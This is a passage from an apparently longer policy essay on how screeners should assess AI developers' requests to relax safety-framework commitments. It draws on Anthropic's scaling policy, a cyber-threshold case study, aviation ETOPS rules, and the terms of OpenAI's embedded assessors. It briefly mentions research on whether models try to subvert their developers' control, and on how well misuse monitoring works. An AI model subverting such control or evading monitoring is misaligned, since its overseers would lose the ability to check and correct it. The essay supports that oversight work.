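Later events don't settle the question either. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version, again requires protection against insiders and recommends that companies across the industry guard even against their own chief executives. Anthropic may have excluded insiders temporarily while it built better controls, or it may have restored the requirement to correct a mistake. A security assessment against the old standard, dated before May 14, would be much more informative. Such a document may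 exist, because outside auditors had already reviewed Anthropic's early designs for ASL-3 controls.

### Why a suspicious revision can still be right

Defenders of a late revision can say that people naturally re-examine a rule when it is about to apply. Engineers who have to build a safeguard find problems that nobody noticed when it was only a paragraph in a policy. Anthropic made this kind of re-examination a rule in March 2025, when it promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Under that promise, many good revisions would come when the company had the most to gain from loosening.

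This is a good reason to use the middle row of the timing table, not the last. The reason is weaker when a developer's late reviews only ever find that its rules are too strict, because engineers who examine a security standard closely enough to find an unnecessary requirement should sometimes find a missing one. A developer can also make its timing less suspicious by holding a first review long before it expects to reach the threshold, when it has less at stake.

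A convenient claim can still be true. Pfizer stood to make money when it asked the FDA to remove the warning from varenicline, and the trial that followed largely supported Pfizer's position. American car makers had an interest in saying that they could not meet the 1975 emission limits, and they were right about 1975. Rejecting either claim because of who benefited would have been a mistake. Critics have motives too, including rivalry and protecting reputations built on predicting that companies will break their promises.

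Most of the FDA's advisers handled the problem well by waiting for the trial. A screener can likewise treat signs of convenience as a reason to ask for better evidence and check it more carefully. For version 2.2, that would have meant asking how many employees had access and having trusted staff try to steal a dummy set of weights. If only a dozen had access and every attempt failed, the revision's timing, eight days before a launch, would hardly matter. The exclusion would be unsafe, however sincere Anthropic was, if hundreds had access and some attempts succeeded.

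## What should a developer's evidence contain, and what should follow acceptance?

There is no agreement on what evidence a developer should provide for loosening its framework. The closest proposals concern individual models. A developer can defend a model with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, such as that the developer has thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks are a good proxy for the real danger, and that the testers brought out the model's full capabilities. They thought that many of these assumptions were still hard to justify, and that development should halt if a developer could not do so.

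Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders working inside a company try to verify or falsify its safety claims and report publicly. In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed grading whole safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. A screener could grade a framework's old and new versions this way, which might reveal a decline that is hard to see in any single edit.

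### Seven things to ask for

These ideas, together with the cases from medicine, nuclear power and car emissions, suggest a standard for loosening revisions. The developer would provide:

1. The original purpose of the commitment, including which harm it was for and who might cause that harm.
2. The exact claim: that the risk is lower than the developer thought, that the requirement is impractical, that the science has changed, or that rivals make it pointless.
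3. Evidence for that claim, with the assumptions it depends on. A developer that makes two claims supports each one separately.
4. The strongest evidence against the change, including objections from its own staff.
5. The verdict on each recent model under the old and new wording, including models it has not yet released.
6. The names of the people who checked the evidence, what they saw, what the developer refused to show them, and who paid them.
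7. The findings that would reverse the change, and the date of the next review.

The developers already accept some of this in principle. OpenAI has written that the most useful test reports specify which claim the test was designed to support. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has stressed that a test has to measure the ability it is meant to measure.

The fourth item is the hardest to get from a developer that wants the change. The screener could ask an employee who opposes the revision to write that part. If nobody opposes it, the developer could assign someone to argue against it, though that may work less well. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that real dissent improved a group's ideas more than an assigned devil's advocate did.

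Not every edit needs all seven items. The table gives a rough scale.

| Possible harm | Example | Evidence needed | After acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small and easy to reverse | Letting a filter answer questions about old, repaired software flaws | A short explanation and a sample of blocked requests | A review after a few months |
| Severe, but the developer could limit it by reversing the change | Removing the filter from some models | All seven items, with outside testing | A trial period with monitoring |
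| Severe and impossible to reverse | Weakening protection against theft of a model's weights | All seven items, with at least two independent kinds of evidence | Monitoring, though it could come too late |

The required probability, *C*/(*B* + *C*), is highest in the last row because reversing the change would not reduce *C*.

### A developer asks to raise its cyber threshold

Suppose a developer's framework covers any model that can break into a small organisation's network without human help. The developer must add a filter that blocks help with attacks and protect the model's weights against theft. The test is a simulated office network with old software and nobody defending it. A model reaches the threshold if it gets in at least once in ten attempts.

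Two small, cheap models have reached the threshold, and the developer says they are harmless. It proposes that a model should count only if it can break into a network with working defences. Its submission is two pages long and makes four arguments:

- Nobody has used either model in a serious attack in the six months since their release.
- In a trial with 40 volunteers, the models made no significant difference to how many people completed a hacking exercise.
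- Rivals offer similar models without a filter.
- The filter blocks 3,000 requests a day from security professionals.

All of this may be true, but it does not justify the change. The screener first asks what the threshold was for. It was meant to address unskilled criminals attacking clinics and town councils, many of which have old software and no security staff, so an undefended network is a realistic target.

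The screener then checks whether the filter was on during the six months without attacks. It was, so those months do not show that the filter was unnecessary. In the trial, 4 of 20 people succeeded without AI and 6 of 20 succeeded with it. The 95% interval for this 10-point difference runs from about −17 to 37 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a very large effect.

To support its argument about rivals, the developer would need evidence that criminals use the rivals' models. The blocked professionals have a real complaint, but the developer could check their identities and exempt them from the filter without changing the threshold. Finally, when the screener asks which models the new wording would reclassify, the answer includes a new flagship model, due for release the following month, that the submission did not mention. The screener sends the submission back.

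Three months later, the developer returns with the narrower claim that its small models give unskilled criminals almost nothing they couldn't get from free hacking tools. An outside team has built 150 simulated networks based on a survey of real small organisations. The team attacked each network with the free tools, then gave each model ten attempts at it. The testers earned a bonus for every network they broke into, to encourage them to get the most out of the models.

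Before starting, the developer and the screener agreed that a model would pass if the team could show, with 95% confidence, that it opened fewer than 2% of networks beyond those the free tools had already opened. If a model opens no extra networks out of 150, the upper bound is about 3/150, or 2%, by the rule of three (slightly less by the exact calculation), so a model that opened even one would fail.

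| Model | Old threshold | Proposed threshold | Extra networks opened, out of 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model A | Reached | Not reached | 0 |
| Small model B | Reached | Not reached | 0 |
| New flagship | Reached | Not reached | 9 |

The developer was right about its small models. But its proposed threshold would also have cleared the flagship, which was dangerous to poorly defended networks even though it could not break into a well-defended one. The developer reports this result and drops its request for the flagship. It also includes two objections from its staff. One is that someone who stole a small model could retrain it for hacking. The other is that a 2% bound is not very reassuring when attacks are cheap, because a criminal who tried 10,000 similar organisations might still get into as many as 200 more than with the free tools.

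The screener refuses the new threshold and accepts a narrower change for six months. Models that pass the 150-network test no longer need the filter, so the two small models lose it and the flagship keeps it. All three keep their protection against theft, because nobody could undo the theft of a model. The developer also has to watch for accounts that attack many organisations at once, which answers part of the second objection. The trial ends early if a small model helps someone break into an organisation that they could not have broken into with the free tools, or if a small model breaks into even one extra network when retested with better prompting. If the developer does nothing, the old rule returns after six months.

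Other results would have led to other decisions.

| Decision | What would have justified it |
| --- | --- |
| Accept | No model opens an extra network, even after the outside team retrains it for hacking, and a larger test brings the bound well below 2% |
| Accept for a trial period | Every model passes the 150-network test, and monitoring could catch the problems that remain |
| Narrow | Some models pass and others fail |
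| Refuse | The small models also open extra networks, or the developer won't allow an outside test |

### How twin-engine airliners won longer routes

Aviation has a long record of loosening a safety rule in stages. American rules required twin-engine airliners to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. The rule dated from when airliners had piston engines, which were much less reliable than jet engines. By the 1980s some twin-engine jets could also fly as far as older aircraft with three or four engines, so airlines had a good case that the limit was too strict.

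The US aviation regulator, the FAA, relaxed the limit by allowing 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977 and then setting conditions, known as ETOPS, for longer flights (FAA, 2007). The table lists the conditions that applied from 1988.

| Maximum time from an airport | First available | Engine shutdowns in flight, per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's experience with that aircraft and engine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
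| 60 minutes | Original rule | No special requirement | No special requirement |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 | One year |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | One year of flights under the 120-minute limit |

An aircraft approved for 120 minutes whose rate was above 0.02 also needed a list of repairs and procedures that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

The stricter engine requirement more than made up for letting aircraft fly an extra hour from an airport. A twin-engine aircraft on an eight-hour flight runs its engines for 16 hours in total. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that one engine stops is 16 × 0.00005, or 0.0008. If the aircraft is then 120 minutes from an airport, the chance that the other engine stops on the way is 2 × 0.00005, or 0.0001. Multiplying the two gives about one double failure in 12 million flights. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and 180 minutes from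 an airport, the same calculation gives about one in 52 million.

This assumes that the engines fail independently, which is not true if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both. The FAA therefore required special procedures for maintenance on both engines. FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) aimed for the same level of safety as aircraft with three or four engines, and it covered more than engines. For example, the cargo fire suppression system had to last for the longest possible diversion, plus 15 minutes of waiting and the landing.

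The FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before it assessed an aircraft and engine. In that time, an engine at the target rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would have about five shutdowns, and one with a rate of 0.05 would have about 12 or 13. The worse engine would have only about a 1.5% chance of five or fewer, so the FAA had enough data to tell them apart.

After approval, the FAA monitored shutdowns across the world's fleet. If the rate for one type rose above the FAA's target, the agency asked the manufacturers what they were doing about it, and it could order repairs or withdraw the approval. Twin-engine aircraft made fewer than 1,000 of these flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. Defense Daily put the later rate at 0.01, or about one shutdown in 6,200 eight-hour flights.

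Some later steps were narrow. In 2000 the FAA allowed flights of up to 207 minutes from an airport, but only in the North Pacific, and only when weather or airport conditions ruled out the normal 180-minute limit.

### What an AI trial could count

A developer could loosen a misuse filter in similar steps, first for security professionals whose identity it has checked, then for a small share of customers, and then for everyone. At each step it could count successful attacks on its safeguards and confirmed cases of misuse, and measure how long it took to respond. It would decide in advance what numbers it needed to see before moving to the next step.

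AI developers have an advantage in collecting such data. Suppose a developer would accept 2 successful misuses per million conversations but not 5. In 2.5 million conversations, it should expect 5 at the lower rate and 12 or 13 at the higher one, the same numbers as for the engines. A popular service could have that many conversations in a day.

The developer might miss some cases of misuse, though, because they can be harder to notice than an engine failure. If monitoring detects only 40% of cases, a true rate of 5 per million will be measured as 2 per million. The developer could estimate the share it misses by having trusted testers carry out fake attacks without warning the monitoring team. That estimate would be too low if real attackers hide better than the testers do.

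The comparison with aircraft has other weaknesses. Engines, like reactor valves, do not adapt the way attackers do. An aircraft can usually land safely after losing one engine, so the FAA could learn from many small failures without waiting for a crash. Misuse of a biology model may come without such warnings. The FAA could also stop an aircraft from flying a route, but a developer cannot switch off a stolen model.

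AI models also change too quickly to build up years of service. The FAA faced a similar problem with the 777, which Boeing wanted approved without a service record. Under a process called early ETOPS, Boeing had to show that the new aircraft did not have the design flaws of earlier ones, pass demanding ground and flight tests, and run a system for reporting and fixing problems. A developer could similarly show that every known attack on its last model fails on the new one. But new attacks would still be a danger, so the new model should start again with a small group of users.

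### What OpenAI's outside assessors can see

Somebody has to check the seven items. The four groups that OpenAI chose in November 2026 are obvious candidates, but their assignments are about OpenAI's models and safeguards. The table draws on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Main question | Some of the terms |
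| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert their developers' control, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training? | Mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers; also publishes findings |
| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)? | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; OpenAI also plans a test of its monitoring |
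| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests? | Six weeks; OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work |

Depending on the assignment, assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and test results, which would be valuable evidence for a screener. For example, METR's work on monitoring could help show whether OpenAI would catch a problem during a trial period, and Transluce can read documents from OpenAI's safety cases.

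None of the assignments that OpenAI and the assessors described includes reviewing changes to the Preparedness Framework. But Transluce can ask for more access and will publicly report what OpenAI refuses, so it could ask for the evidence behind the framework's forthcoming third version.

The existing terms would also need to change to suit such a review. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with them. Such an employee therefore could not discuss an objection to a revision with Apollo without the company knowing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where such objections might appear. OpenAI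 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo thought OpenAI had narrowed the work. Apollo's head of research said OpenAI treated it as covering "one part of one model's training".

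Anthropic's policy has better terms for reviewing its Risk Reports. Anthropic promises to give reviewers nearly everything and lets them publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. But the policy requires a full review only if a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. It does not require such a review of changes to the policy itself, though Anthropic could add that requirement in one sentence.

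### Fixing the conditions for change in advance

Under ETOPS, airlines knew what shutdown rate they needed before they applied. An AI developer could likewise write down, when it adopts a threshold, what would show that the threshold is too strict or too loose. The developer in the cyber example might promise to raise its threshold if models that reach it open no extra networks out of 150, and to lower it if a model below it opens any. The developer would choose these conditions before knowing which model would benefit, so the timing of a later revision would be less suspicious.

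The list of assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart want from developers would be a good starting point. For instance, if a threshold depends on the assumption that criminals cannot combine several weak models, evidence that they do so should trigger a review.

Anthropic's general rule for changing the safeguards described in its Risk Reports is that it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. This is a useful promise about results, but Anthropic doesn't specify how it would measure an increase in risk, and the rule covers safeguards in use, not the wording of thresholds.

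Conditions written in advance can become outdated too, for example when every new model gets full marks on the chosen test. The FAA let an airline apply with less than a year's experience if it had equivalent evidence, but still required at least one validation flight. A developer could also propose substitute evidence, as long as it does so before seeing the results and somebody outside the company agrees that the new evidence is at least as strong.

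### Secret evidence, urgent changes and cost

Some evidence, such as the steps at which a model helped someone make a weapon, is too dangerous to publish, and other evidence contains trade secrets. The developer can show both kinds to a trusted assessor, who publishes a conclusion and says how much the secret evidence mattered to it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

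This works only if the assessor is free to disagree in public. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed this, so readers could take it into account. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A framework revision might be written with those models in mind. Transluce will at least give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

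*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. But if the problem is that a revision lacks evidence, the developer should postpone the revision until the assessment is public.

Sometimes a change cannot wait for a full submission. For example, a hospital under cyberattack might need a model to analyse malicious code that the cyber filter blocks. The screener could exempt the hospital's security staff for two weeks and ask for evidence afterwards. The exemption would expire automatically, so the developer could not make it permanent by doing nothing. A launch date the developer chose would not justify this kind of exemption, because it is not an emergency.

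The cost of testing is also a fair concern. In the cyber example, ten attempts at each of 150 networks makes 1,500 runs. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a much harder network, the median cost per run was $168. At that price, 1,500 runs would cost about $250,000 per model, plus the cost of building the networks and paying the testers. But California's law applies to companies with revenue above $500 million, and $250,000 is 0.05% of that. A small developer could share the networks with others or ask for a smaller change that needs less evidence.

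### Would a hard test make commitments vaguer?

A developer that expects loosening a commitment to be difficult may write a vague one to begin with. If its framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, it can weaken them without changing the text, and the screener never receives a submission. This is the most serious objection to a demanding standard, because such a standard could leave the public with less protection than a lenient one.

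Frameworks have already become vaguer in places. OpenAI replaced its ceiling on risk with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it, and Anthropic describes the goals in its Roadmap as "not hard commitments". Neither company faced a strict test for loosening its commitments, so vagueness has other causes, including uncertainty about what future models will need. But a strict test could encourage more vagueness.

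A screener can remove part of the incentive to be vague by treating a switch from a specific rule to a vague one as a loosening revision. The developer would then have to show how the new wording applies to its recent models. For wording that was vague from the start, the screener could follow the contract law principle that courts may read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. A developer that promised "appropriate" safeguards would have to meet the strictest reasonable reading, so it would gain less by being vague.

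It also helps to set the conditions for release in advance, because a developer risks less by making a precise promise if it knows what evidence would release it from that promise. The developer could make the promise for a year at a time, with a review before it expires. If the developer wanted a weaker promise for the next year, it would still have to provide the seven items, since otherwise it could loosen any promise by waiting for it to expire.

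None of this can force a company to make a precise promise in a voluntary framework. Lawmakers can impose precise requirements, as Congress did when it set emission limits that car makers could not rewrite. New York's proposed minimum standards for frameworks could have a similar effect if the state makes them specific enough. Until then, a screener that wants precise commitments has to make justified revisions reasonably easy by answering quickly and accepting good evidence even when it favours the company.
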